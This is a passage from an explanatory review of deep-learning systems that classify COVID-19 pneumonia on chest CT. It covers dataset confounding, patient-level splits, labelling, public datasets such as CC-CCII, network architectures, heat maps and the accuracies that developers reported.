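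The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to infection. For example, 16 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed took their pneumonia controls from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five. A network comparing these children with adult COVID-19 patients can score well by distinguishing children from adults. A table of age and sex for each group would reveal the problem, but 26 of the 37 deep-learning papers in the review did not report demographics for their data partitions.

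It helps to match the COVID-19 and other pneumonia groups. Zhang and colleagues matched theirs by the share of the lung that was diseased, so that the network could not just treat the sicker-looking lung as COVID-19. Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning–Based COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification Using Chest CT Images*, matched theirs by age and sex.

### Which hospitals and dates supply each group

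Nguyen and colleagues collected scans at a medical centre in Texas. The COVID-19 scans date from March to November 2020 and the comparison scans from March to May 2019. Because the comparison scans predate the pandemic, none of those patients had COVID-19, which rules out mislabelling from false-negative tests. But a classifier could also tell the two groups apart by anything else that changed at the hospital between 2019 and 2020, such as scanner software, image settings or the reasons for ordering a CT.

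This is an example of source confounding, a link between diagnosis and hospital, scanner or date that lets a network score well without recognising disease. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and 90 percent of the scans from hospital A show patients with COVID-19, compared with 10 percent from hospital B. A network that recognises only the hospital could label every scan from A as COVID-19 and every scan from B as not COVID-19. It would be right about 900 scans from each hospital, for an accuracy of 90 percent.

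Its AUC is also 0.90. If we pick one COVID-19 patient and one other patient at random, the first comes from A and the second from B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the network orders these pairs correctly. Both come from the same hospital with probability 0.18, and these ties count as half, adding 0.09. At a third hospital, the network's scores have no connection with disease, and the AUC falls to 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues saw AUCs fall close to that level when they tested networks on datasets from countries absent from the training data.

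An internal test can't reveal this, because its patients come from A and B in the same proportions as the training patients. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital can reveal it, since in the example the AUC would be 0.5 at both.

*Hyperparameter Optimization for COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Chest CT* combined three public collections. All 856 of its COVID-19 scans came from MosMedData, a dataset from Moscow hospitals, as did 254 of its 1,319 other scans. The remaining 1,065 came from a collection of lung nodule scans and one of lung fibrosis scans. A program that labelled every Moscow scan as COVID-19 and all others as negative would be right 88 percent of the time and have an AUC of 0.90. The network may not have used the scans' source, but a score near those levels would not be evidence that it had recognised COVID-19.

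The imbalance can be harder to notice when one team collects all the scans. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on patients in four Chinese cities, and the share with COVID-19 varied widely from city to city. The table leaves out people with normal lungs.

| City | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia | Share with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yichang | 155 | 36 | 81% |
| Wuhan | 201 | 144 | 58% |
| Guangzhou | 20 | 57 | 26% |
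| Hefei | 41 | 128 | 24% |

Someone who knew only the city could classify 69 percent of these 782 patients correctly, with an AUC of 0.73. Hospitals in the same four cities belonged to the consortium that supplied the training scans. If those scans had a similar imbalance, the network could have lowered its training error by learning the differences between hospitals. Papers should therefore give the number of patients with each diagnosis by hospital and year, rather than only a total for each diagnosis and a separate list of hospitals.

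### How the patients are split

A chest CT can contain hundreds of slices, and many early networks processed them one at a time. If developers pool the slices and assign them to training and test sets at random, slices from one patient usually end up in both. If each patient has 40 slices and each slice has an 80 percent chance of going into training, the probability that a patient has none in the training set is 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, so practically every test patient also has slices there. For each test slice, on average 31 of the same patient's other 39 slices are in the training set, and adjacent slices show almost the same anatomy.

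In *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*, Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy changes when the data are split by slice rather than by patient. They collected about 83,000 slices from 178 COVID-19 patients and 156 healthy people in Isfahan, Iran. COVID-Net, a published network, was 99 percent accurate when they split by slice and 60 percent accurate when they split by patient. The team also built a small network with three convolutional layers for the comparison, and its accuracy fell from 99 to 58 percent.

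Those numbers probably overstate the usual effect. Distinguishing COVID-19 from healthy lungs should be fairly easy, so an accuracy of 60 percent suggests that the networks learned poorly from this dataset. Several others had accuracies near 50 percent even when the team split by slice. Still, the same networks scored very differently on the same data depending on how it was split, and a near-perfect result from a slice-level split is weak evidence of accuracy on new patients.

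Readers can look for the number of patients in each set. If a paper gives only image counts, or describes a random split of "images", slices from the same patient may be in more than one set. But the wording is easy to misread. Parsarad and colleagues list Zhang's study among those that split by slice, while Zhang and colleagues write that they assigned patients to the sets at random and kept each patient's scans together.

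A test on 4,000 CT slices from 100 patients has far fewer than 4,000 independent observations, so a confidence interval that treats every slice as independent will be much too narrow.

### Who assigns the labels

The person labelling a scan may have to diagnose the patient from the same scan that the network will read. The network's score then measures how well it agrees with that person, who may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used RT-PCR to define COVID-19 in their main dataset, but when they compared their system with practising radiologists, they used the consensus of four senior radiologists as the correct answer. That comparison can't show whether the system detects something that senior radiologists miss.

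Labelling single slices is also difficult because a COVID-19 patient's scan has many slices with no visible disease. Giving them all the patient's diagnosis teaches the network that some normal lung is COVID-19. Parsarad and colleagues instead labelled a slice as COVID-19 if it showed ground-glass opacity, but a network trained that way learns to detect the opacity, which other pneumonias also cause. For patients with either kind of pneumonia, Gunraj and colleagues kept only the slices marked as abnormal, and the São Paulo study picked one slice per scan by hand. Both choices remove normal slices, but in a hospital a person or a program would have to make the same selection before the network could read the scan.

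Written radiology reports are another source of labels. In the Texas study, a chest radiologist read the 2019 reports and decided whether each described signs of infection. These labels are independent of the network's output, but they still depend on what another radiologist saw on the CT. Extracting labels from reports automatically takes less work but produces more errors. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) examines the labels of CT-RATE, a large public chest CT dataset, and lists negation, uncertain wording and ambiguous definitions among the causes of such errors.

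Researchers sometimes disagree about how to label the same scans. MosMedData has 254 scans in its category for no signs of viral pneumonia. *Hyperparameter Optimization for COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Chest CT* counts them as non-COVID-19. Nguyen and colleagues made the safer choice to leave them out, because the category may contain patients with and without COVID-19.

### CC-CCII and other public datasets

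Many groups had no scans of their own and relied on public data. One of the most widely used collections is CC-CCII, named after the China Consortium of Chest CT Image Investigation, which Zhang and colleagues assembled from hospitals in Guangdong, Anhui, Sichuan, Jiangsu and Hubei. It contains 617,775 slices from 6,752 scans of 4,154 patients. The team used scans from 2,778 of these patients for the diagnostic network: 917 with COVID-19, 983 with other pneumonias and 878 with normal lungs. Patients were classed as having COVID-19 if they had pneumonia and a positive RT-PCR test. The other pneumonias were viral or bacterial (including mycoplasma), and doctors had diagnosed them from clinical, radiological and laboratory findings. It is unclear whether every patient in this group had an identified pathogen.

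Radiologists with 5 to 15 years of experience checked image quality and recorded whether lesions were present. Five colleagues senior to them then verified the labels on a random tenth of the images. This checking was more careful than in most public datasets, and the number of patients was large for early 2020.

The files nevertheless had serious faults. In *Automated Model Design and Benchmarking of 3D Deep Learning Models*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) audited the first version and found damaged files, inconsistent file types, repeated or noisy slices, slices in the wrong order, and a mix of scans with and without the lungs isolated. Slices in the wrong order are especially harmful to a network that processes the scan as a three-dimensional volume. If scans with isolated lungs were more common in one diagnosis than another, their black background would indicate the diagnosis. Gunraj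 and colleagues excluded scans without a background for a similar reason.

He and colleagues' cleaned version contains 340,190 slices from 3,993 scans of 2,698 patients, about a third fewer patients than the full collection. Most of the missing patients were probably never in the public release, in which Nguyen and colleagues counted 2,742 patients and 4,178 scans. The cleaning therefore seems to have removed many slices but few patients.

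Information lost from a scan is harder to restore. Hospitals save scans in DICOM, a format that stores Hounsfield values along with the scanner's details and settings. According to *CAD systems for COVID-19 diagnosis and disease stage classification*, CC-CCII supplies JPG and PNG images between 256 and 2,592 pixels wide. Nguyen and colleagues found no scanner make or pixel size, and some images had brightness values from 0 to 255 instead of Hounsfield units.

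Such a conversion can't be reversed without knowing the range it covered. If 0 to 255 represents −1,000 to 400 HU, a brightness of 100 means about −451 HU, which is far too dense for healthy lung. If it represents −1,350 to 150 HU, the same brightness means about −762 HU, a normal value. If hospitals exported their scans differently, brightness also helps identify the hospital. The Cancer Imaging Archive's collection kept its Hounsfield values when its curators converted it from DICOM, but *A multicenter evaluation of a deep learning software (LungQuant)* found that it included no acquisition settings or patient information.

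Researchers also repackage public datasets under new names. Gunraj and colleagues built COVIDx-CT (104,009 slices from 1,489 patients) from CC-CCII and stated where the scans came from. Someone who missed that statement could train on one dataset and test on the other, believing that the patients were different. Roberts and colleagues call datasets assembled from several others "Frankenstein datasets". One paper in their review claimed an external test on a dataset that already contained both of the datasets used for training. *Comparing Different Data Partitioning Strategies for Segmenting Areas Affected by COVID-19* used two small public datasets, of 20 and nine scans, that had seven scans in common. Readers have to trace each dataset to its original hospitals to check whether the patients are different.

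### Evidence that networks take shortcuts

The faults described so far can lead a network to use the wrong information, and a few studies show this happening on CT. In their first experiments, Gunraj and colleagues highlighted the parts of an image that most affected the result and found that their network relied on the scanner's patient table and on imaging artefacts. They then trained the network with everything outside the body removed. This stops the network from using the table, but noise and sharpness inside the lungs still depend on the scanner.

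Altaf, Islam and Akhtar (2021), in *Resetting the baseline*, studied COVID-CT, a dataset of 349 COVID-19 images and 397 others. Its creators took the COVID-19 images from papers about the disease. They selected them by reading the captions in 760 preprints, according to *Detection of COVID-19 from CT scan images*. *Analyze COVID-19 CT images based on evolutionary algorithm with dynamic searching space* notes that many of these images are degraded and carry stray marks. Images from the same publication also tend to share cropping, contrast and other features unrelated to infection.

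An earlier study by Pham split these images at random and reported up to 96.2 percent accuracy. Altaf and colleagues repeated it with the same 14 networks and settings but sorted the images by file name before splitting them. Images from the same source have similar names, so most of them fell on the same side of the split. Accuracy for the best network, DenseNet-201, dropped to 75.9 percent, and every network lost at least 14 percentage points.

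The researchers also asked a person who didn't know that the pictures were CT scans to match test images to the most similar training images. The matches had the correct diagnosis. This demonstration used only a few examples, but the team followed it with larger tests. The best score from any network was 95 percent when every test image had a lookalike in the training set, 83 percent when half of them did, and 77 percent with the sorted split.

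These results are strong evidence that the random split inflated the scores. The 349 COVID-19 images came from only 216 people, so the results don't separate the effect of shared sources from that of shared patients. Some of the comparison images did not show pneumonia, so the 76 percent isn't an estimate for the harder task of separating COVID-19 from other pneumonias.

Roberts and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which Maguolo and a co-author removed the lungs from chest X-rays. Their network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. CT researchers can run the same check by blanking out the lungs. Any accuracy above chance would then have to come from something other than visible lung disease.

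### What the systematic reviews found

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212, judged 415 relevant from titles and abstracts, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. They then required the papers to give enough detail for another group to reproduce the work. Deep-learning papers had to meet eight items from the CLAIM checklist, and other papers needed at least 6 of 36 points on a quality score for radiomics. Of the 61 papers that passed, 18 applied deep learning to diagnosis from CT.

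Most of the rejected papers left out basic information. Of the rejected deep-learning papers, 61 percent did not adequately explain how the developers chose the final model, 58 percent how they prepared the images, and 49 percent how they trained the network.

For the 61 papers that passed, the reviewers used PROBAST, which rates the risk of bias in four areas: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. They rated 54 papers at high risk in at least one area and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one. The choice of participants was the most common weakness, with only six papers at low risk. Among the 37 deep-learning papers, 29 had no external test and 23 gave no confidence intervals. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was potentially useful in the clinic, because no paper combined a reproducible description, sound methods and sufficient external testing.

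That conclusion applies to the models as published. The reviewers stress that excluding a paper for poor documentation was not a judgement on its model's quality, so some of the excluded models may have worked well. They excluded several papers they considered good from journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*, where Zhang and colleagues published.

A broader review in the *BMJ* by Wynants and colleagues, updated as new studies appeared, reached a similar verdict. It covered prediction models for COVID-19 based on any kind of clinical data, and an early version included 107 studies with 145 models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it rated all of them at high risk of bias, citing unrepresentative control patients and overly optimistic results. Most of these models did not have to tell one pneumonia from another on CT, so the review is better evidence about how researchers worked in 2020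 than about this task.

### How far speed and scarcity excuse the faults

Developers were working in an emergency, with few scans and legal limits on sharing them. *COVID-CT* argued that images copied from papers would not greatly harm diagnostic accuracy, and that a single slice often contains enough information for a decision. Gunraj and colleagues said their network was not yet ready for clinical use and released it so that others could build on it.

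Many of the weaknesses in the early datasets were understandable. In February 2020, when most patients were in Hubei, nobody could have collected thousands of COVID-19 scans evenly from many countries. Using comparison scans from 2019 was a sensible way to avoid including patients with undetected COVID-19. Even a poor public dataset helped groups without hospital partners start work, as long as they treated their results as preliminary.

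The scarcity of scans does not excuse faults that developers could easily have avoided. Splitting by patient takes no more data than splitting by slice, provided the files identify the patients. Developers could also have stated the ages of their controls, counted the diagnoses at each hospital and described how they prepared the images without collecting more scans. Scarcity may explain why a group had no external test, but it does not justify claiming that a network without one is ready for hospitals. It also became a weaker excuse over time. CC-CCII offered scans from thousands of patients from 2020 on, yet Parsarad and colleagues list several papers from 2022 that still split their data by slice.

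## How a network turns a scan into a diagnosis

A classifier takes a stack of CT slices containing millions of Hounsfield values and returns a score for each diagnosis. Most systems first resample the scan, limit its range of values and isolate the lungs. The network then extracts features, combines them across the scan and converts the result into a probability, which is compared with a cut-off to give a diagnosis.

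### Preparing the images

Networks usually need images with a fixed number of pixels, but a pixel covers more of the body on some scans than on others. The original images in *Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for COVID-19 Infection Detection and Classification* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) were 512 × 512 pixels, covering a square 260 mm wide in patients with community-acquired pneumonia (CAP) and 350 or 400 mm wide in patients with COVID-19. If a program shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels without correcting for this difference, lungs 250 mm across would span 215 pixels in a CAP scan but only 140 or 160 in a COVID-19 scan. A network could then separate the groups by the apparent size of the lungs. Resampling every scan to the same number of millimetres per pixel removes that clue. Noise and sharpness would still differ, because no scanner model in the study supplied both COVID-19 and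 CAP scans.

Slice thickness also varies. *Robust framework for COVID-19 identification from a multicenter dataset of chest CT* (Khademi, Heidarian and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on 2 mm slices and tested it on slices of 1.5 to 6 mm. Each pixel value is an average through the thickness of the slice. If solid tissue at 0 HU fills a third of a 6 mm slice and healthy lung at −850 HU fills the rest, the scanner records about −567 HU, which looks like ground glass. On 2 mm slices, the same spot could appear as one solid slice and two normal ones.

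In Jaiswal and colleagues' set-up, COVNet's preparation step cuts the number of slices to a fifth. For lungs 300 mm tall, a scan with 1 mm slices goes from 300 slices to 60, spaced 5 mm apart, while a scan with 5 mm slices goes from 60 to 12, spaced 25 mm apart. If the software keeps only every fifth slice, a patch of haze 15 mm tall could fall between two of those 12.

The next step clips the Hounsfield values to a range from *low* to *high* and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1:

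x = (HU − low) / (high − low)

Values below the range become 0 and values above it become 1. The following ranges come from Jaiswal and colleagues, and the formula gives the brightness values.

| Network | Range kept (HU) | Ground glass at −600 HU | Consolidation at 30 HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVNet | −1,250 to 250 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| DeCoVnet | −1,200 to 600 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| AD3D-MIL | −1,024 to 600 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

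The exact range probably matters less than using the same one in training and in the clinic. Running COVNet on images prepared for AD3D-MIL would make every patch of haze look much less dense than those in COVNet's training scans.

Hu and colleagues' program slides a window of constant width along the scale to find where it covers most of the scan's pixel values, rather than using a fixed range. That helps when a hospital has stored its values with an offset. But extensive consolidation could also move the window, so the same tissue might look brighter or darker in a very sick patient than in a mildly ill one.

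### Finding the lungs

Lung segmentation software marks which pixels belong to the lungs, and a program then blanks out the rest so the network can't use the scanner's table or a breathing tube outside the chest. The code page *COVID-19 Detection Neural Network (COVNet)* (2020) calls for a masked CT and the mask itself for each patient. COVNet's output therefore depends on segmentation software that isn't part of the network.

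Healthy lung is easy to find on CT because it is much darker than its surroundings. Hofmanninger, Prayer and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic lung segmentation in routine imaging is primarily a data diversity problem*, explain that methods based on this contrast fail on consolidation, effusion and other dense changes. A solid patch against the chest wall has nearly the same density as the wall, so the software may remove both. This error is a particular problem for COVID-19, which tends to affect the periphery of the lung.

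The usual measure of a mask is the Dice coefficient, which compares the software's mask X with a correct mask Y:

Dice = 2 × |X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Hofmanninger and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common network for labelling pixels, on several sets of 36 scans. On 62 test scans, the U-Net scored 0.96 after training on routine hospital scans, 0.94 after training on one public collection, and 0.92 after training on another. Using another type of network changed the average score by no more than 0.02.

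A lung mask can have a high Dice score and still miss something important. For example, a mask that is perfect except for missing a consolidation that fills 3 percent of the lung scores 0.985.

The definition of "lung" matters too. Hofmanninger and colleagues deliberately included pleural effusions in their masks, while the annotators of one public dataset had left some out. Effusion was the strongest sign against COVID-19 in the radiologists' comparison of Hunan and Rhode Island patients, so a mask that excludes it removes useful evidence. Both definitions exclude enlarged lymph nodes between the lungs. Jaiswal and colleagues used Hofmanninger's network for AD3D-MIL and two other segmentation networks for COVNet and DeCoVnet, and judged all the masks good enough by eye.

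Jin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis*, reported an average Dice score of 0.93 for segmentation, but the interval reached down to 0.60. They used the segmentation as a soft mask, which dims doubtful tissue instead of deleting it. They also show two patients their system misclassified, probably because the lesions were too small or too close to the lung's margin. *LobePrior segments lung lobes on computed tomography images* (2026) still describes automatic lobe segmentation in scans with extensive opacities as an open challenge.

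### Convolution and training

The main operation in most of these networks is convolution. A small grid of numbers, the kernel, moves across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products:

y(i, j) = b + Σ k(a, c) × x(i + a, j + c)

The sum runs over the cells of the kernel k, and b is a constant. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. With b = 0, it returns zero in uniform tissue and a large value where dark lung on the left meets haze on the right. The network typically sets negative results to zero and passes the resulting map to another layer, whose kernels combine simple edges into textures and shapes. Pooling steps shrink the maps, so later values draw on larger parts of the image.

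The numbers in the kernels are learned during training. For each training example, the network assigns a probability p to the correct diagnosis, and a loss function measures the error. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −ln p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. The training program calculates how a small change in each number would affect the loss, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands of times. The network can reduce the loss by learning differences between scanners as well as signs of the disease.

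Hu and colleagues added two factors:

L = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^γ × ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of training images and wᵢ gives rare diagnoses more weight. The factor (1 − pᵢ)^γ reduces the influence of images that the network already classifies well. With γ = 1, as in their experiments, the two losses above become 0.011 and 1.29, so the harder image counts about 120 times as much as the easier one instead of 15 times. They wanted the network to learn from mild COVID-19, where a small lesion is easy to mistake for no pneumonia. But this loss also gives extra influence to images with wrong labels, which tend to be hard to classify.

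### COVNet, DeCoVnet and AD3D-MIL

COVNet applies the same two-dimensional network, ResNet-50, to every slice. A ResNet, or residual network, adds each block's output to its input, which makes a network of 50 layers easier to train. Its numbers start from values learned on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Each slice i comes out as a list of features hᵢⱼ, and COVNet keeps the highest value of each feature across the slices:

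fⱼ = maxᵢ hᵢⱼ

A final layer turns this single list into a diagnosis. The design assumes that one slice with a strong sign is enough, which suits a disease that may occupy only a small part of the lungs. Neither the number of slices showing the sign nor the order of the slices affects the result. COVNet can detect disease near the lung's surface or in both lungs, because a single slice can show this. It can detect a concentration in the lower lobes only indirectly, through features that respond to haze together with the anatomy of the lung bases.

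DeCoVnet uses three-dimensional kernels, which cover several slices at once. It can therefore follow a vessel or the edge of a lesion from one slice to the next, which helps when a diagnosis depends on three-dimensional shape. After an initial stage and four residual blocks, its classifier alternates convolution and pooling until one set of probabilities remains for the whole scan. Three-dimensional kernels make a network larger than its two-dimensional equivalent, because a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel has 27 weights and a 3 × 3 kernel has 9. DeCoVnet also starts training from random weights, whereas COVNet starts from weights already trained on photographs. Jin and colleagues chose a slice-based network partly because it was easier to train within the 11 gigabytes of memory on common graphics cards.

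In a three-dimensional network, a kernel three slices deep covers 3 mm of lung when slices are 1 mm apart and 15 mm when they are 5 mm apart, unless software first converts the scans to the same spacing.

AD3D-MIL takes its convolution layers from DeCoVnet but combines their output differently. It treats the scan as a "bag" of instances, each a list of features from part of the scan. Only the bag has a label. This approach, multiple instance learning, avoids telling the network that every part of a COVID-19 patient's lungs shows COVID-19. The network gives instance k an attention weight aₖ and adds up the weighted features:

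aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), where eₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ

This is the standard form of attention pooling. The network learns V and w during training and uses them to turn an instance's features hₖ into a relevance score eₖ. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a scan has three instances with two features each. The first feature responds to peripheral haze and the second to small central nodules.

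| Instance | Haze | Nodules | Relevance score e | Attention weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |

Taking the maximum gives (0.9, 0.8), which combines strong haze and strong nodules even though no single instance has both. Attention gives (0.66, 0.27), which mostly reflects the first instance. If the nodules are the better clue to the true diagnosis, attention has nearly lost a clue that the maximum preserves, though further training could raise the second instance's score.

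Adding 20 more instances like the third, as might happen with a longer scan or thinner slices, leaves the maximum unchanged but lowers the attention result to (0.30, 0.16), because many small weights add up. But a single noisy instance with a haze value of 0.95 would replace the true value in the maximum, and such an error becomes more likely as the number of instances grows.

Multiple instance learning usually assumes that a positive bag contains at least one positive instance. That assumption works for distinguishing COVID-19 from healthy lungs, where one lesion is enough to decide. It works less well for distinguishing COVID-19 from other pneumonias, because part of the evidence is how lesions are distributed across both lungs, which a single instance may not show. In the tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, however, the choice among the three designs mattered less than the training data.

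### Capsules and pretrained encoders

Capsule networks are designed to keep information about how parts of an image are arranged, much of which ordinary pooling discards. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that a feature is present, and its direction represents properties such as angle or size. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the next layer, and predictions that agree are given more weight. This is called routing by agreement. It could help if COVID-19 lesions have a characteristic arrangement, which would have to be shown separately.

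Khademi and colleagues built a two-stage classifier from capsule networks. For the training data, a radiologist marked the slices with visible infection in 55 patients with COVID-19 and 25 with community-acquired pneumonia (CAP). The radiologist marked 4,993 slices, about 62 per patient, in scans of 68 to 195 slices.

They also describe other ways of combining slices, from a competition they organised in 2021. One team divided each scan into 20 groups of slices, calculated the percentage of slices in each group classed as COVID-19 and as CAP, and gave those percentages to a second classifier. This preserves information about both the amount of disease and its height in the lungs. Another team trained only on the middle slices, such as the middle 80, even though COVID-19 pneumonia is most common in the lower lobes.

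Some recent systems start from an encoder trained on medical images paired with text. *Vision-Language Model Based Multi-Expert Fusion for CT Image Classification* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that uses one such encoder, MedSigLIP, to separate COVID-19 from non-COVID-19 scans. The entry uses only the image half of MedSigLIP, so the classifier receives no text about the patient. In one version, MedSigLIP processes 24 slices separately and the program averages their probabilities. Averaging assumes that the signal is spread over much of the scan. If four slices score 0.95 and the other 20 score 0.1, the scan scores only 0.24. During training, the program uses a random run of 12 neighbouring slices to save memory, and in early disease that run may contain no lesion.

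A second version passes the slice features through a Transformer, a network that uses attention to relate the slices to one another. It classified 95.4 percent of the 347 validation scans correctly, compared with 96.0 percent for a simple classifier on the joined slice features, a difference of two scans. Because the difference is so small and 39 of the validation scans were also in the training set, the comparison can't show whether relating the slices helps.

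### What labels each design needs

| Design | Assumed location of the signal | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|
| COVNet | The strongest example of each feature on any slice | Patient |
| DeCoVnet | Shapes that continue across slices | Patient |
| AD3D-MIL | A few informative parts of the scan | Patient |
| Khademi and colleagues | Slices with visible infection | Patient, plus slices for some patients |
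| Bai, Lu and colleagues, averaging version | Many slices across the scan | Scan |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outlined lesions | Patient, plus pixels for outlining lesions |

Patient labels take the least work, since hospitals already have the diagnosis, but they leave the network to find the relevant part of the scan. With few patients, it may learn to rely on something other than the disease. Slice labels narrow the search but take a radiologist's time. Pixel labels take far more, and Jin and colleagues point out that Zhang's lesion segmentation still had a Dice score of only about 0.66. An outline marks where a lesion is but does not identify its cause, so detailed labels do not by themselves make it easier to tell pneumonias apart.

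### From score to answer

The last layer produces a raw score sₖ for each diagnosis, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The network's output score can be read as a probability only for patients like those in training. Suppose a well-calibrated network was trained on equal numbers of COVID-19 and other pneumonia cases, and it gives a patient a COVID-19 score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. At a hospital where COVID-19 causes 10 percent of pneumonias, the odds should be 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, a probability of 31 percent. With a cut-off of 0.5, this correction changes the patient's result from positive to negative.

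When a system combines several networks, its diagnosis can also depend on whether it takes a majority vote or averages their scores. Jaiswal and colleagues used a vote among the five versions of each design. If three versions score a scan at 0.45 and two at 0.9, the majority vote at a cut-off of 0.5 is negative, but the average score of 0.63 is positive.

### What a heat map shows

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score. Jin and colleagues made theirs with Guided Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient, the change in the score when a feature or pixel changes slightly. Hu and colleagues used integrated gradients, which start from a blank image x′ and gradually turn it into the patient's image x. The importance of pixel i is

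φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here S is the score for a diagnosis, and α runs from 0 (the blank image) to 1 (the full scan). Hu and colleagues approximated the integral in 25 steps. They then multiplied together the maps from three depths of the network, blurred the result, applied a threshold and drew boxes around the larger areas that remained.

Because the blank image was all zeros, the first factor in the formula gives zero importance to any pixel with a value of zero. If a lung mask has blanked out everything outside the lungs, the map cannot highlight anything there, even if the outline of the mask affected the score. Healthy lung is also dark and tends to receive little importance, while lesions are bright. The map will therefore tend to highlight lesions whatever the network has learned about them.

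Even a map without this tendency shows only where the influential pixels are. A network that separates pneumonia from healthy lungs and one that separates two pneumonias by the texture of their haze both have to use the lesions, so their maps could look the same. Scanner noise and sharpness also affect the pixels inside a lesion, so a network that relies on them could still produce a map centred on diseased lung. Scanning the same patients on two machines would be a better test, because the diagnosis should not change with the scanner. Maps are more useful for exposing faults, as when Gunraj and colleagues used them to find that their network was relying on the patient table.

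Testing a network's features can reveal more than a map. Bai, Lu and colleagues froze the weights of their trained three-dimensional COVID-19 network and trained only a new final layer to identify which of four sources a scan came from. It was right for 91 percent of validation scans, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. The network's features clearly contained information about the hospital, although the experiment doesn't establish how much of it the original COVID-19 classifier used. For test scans that seemed to come from one of the sources, the team used the three-dimensional network's prediction alone, because it had made no errors on validation scans from that source. For the other three sources, they combined its vote with those of the two MedSigLIP versions.

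## The accuracy that developers reported

COVNet was one of the first classifiers to undergo a large test. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia*, by Li, Qin and colleagues, reported in 2020 that it recognised 90 percent of COVID-19 scans and correctly ruled out the disease in 96 percent of the others. Zhang and colleagues published similar figures in May 2020. *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, by Harmon and colleagues, followed in August, and a paper by Jin and colleagues in October.

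Three other studies are important because of the patients they tested. *Machine Learning Automatically Detects COVID-19 using Chest CTs* (Mortani Barbosa, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020) used scans from 16 institutions in North America and Europe and listed the errors for each comparison group. *An externally validated fully automated deep learning algorithm to classify COVID-19* (Vaidyanathan, Guiot and colleagues, 2022) tested its network at a centre that had supplied no training scans. IDANNet, a Chinese network, was tested on patients whose scans had already made radiologists suspect COVID-19.

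Sensitivity and specificity in the table are for COVID-19 against everything else in the test.

| Study | Comparison group in the test | Hospitals | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (COVNet) | 175 CAP scans, 132 without pneumonia | Six in China | Internal | 90% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first test | 91 patients with other pneumonia, 86 with normal lungs | Chinese consortium | Internal | 95% | 91% | 0.98 |
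| Zhang and colleagues, outside China | Other pneumonia and normal lungs | Ecuador and an open source | External | 87% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Harmon and colleagues | 140 patients with other pneumonia, 871 others | China, Italy, Japan, US | Mostly internal | 84% | 93% | 0.95 |
| Jin and colleagues, main test | 668 CAP scans, 62 influenza, 1,234 without pneumonia | Three in Wuhan, plus public data | Internal | 87% | 97% | 0.97 |
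| Jin and colleagues, CC-CCII | Common pneumonia and normal lungs | Chinese consortium | External | 78% | 94% | 0.92 |
| Mortani Barbosa and colleagues | 33 other pneumonia, 33 interstitial lung disease, 34 without disease | 16 in North America and Europe | Internal | 90% | 83% | 0.93 |
| IDANNet | 73 patients with suspicious scans but no COVID-19 | Two in China | External | 81% | 82% | 0.87 |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 60 patients with influenza or CAP, 76 without infection | One | External | – | – | 0.90 |

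In most of these tests, many of the patients without COVID-19 did not have pneumonia at all, so the specificity against other pneumonias is usually lower than the one in the table. For several studies, we can calculate how much lower it could be.

### COVNet's 13 false positives

Li and colleagues collected 4,352 scans from 3,322 patients at six hospitals. HospiMedica's *AI Chest CT Analysis Distinguishes COVID-19 from Pneumonia* lists 1,296 scans with COVID-19, 1,735 with community-acquired pneumonia and 1,325 without pneumonia, which add up to four more than that total. COVNet recognised 114 of the 127 COVID-19 scans in the test set and correctly ruled out COVID-19 in 294 of the 307 others.

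Only 175 of those 307 scans showed CAP, and the abstract does not state how many of the 13 false positives were among them. COVNet's specificity against CAP could therefore be anywhere from 92.6 percent (162 of 175), if all 13 were CAP scans, to 100 percent, if none were, compared with 96 percent for all 307 scans. It was probably close to the lower figure, because a scan without pneumonia is much harder to mistake for COVID-19. When Mortani Barbosa and colleagues retrained COVNet on their own data, it flagged none of 34 scans without disease.

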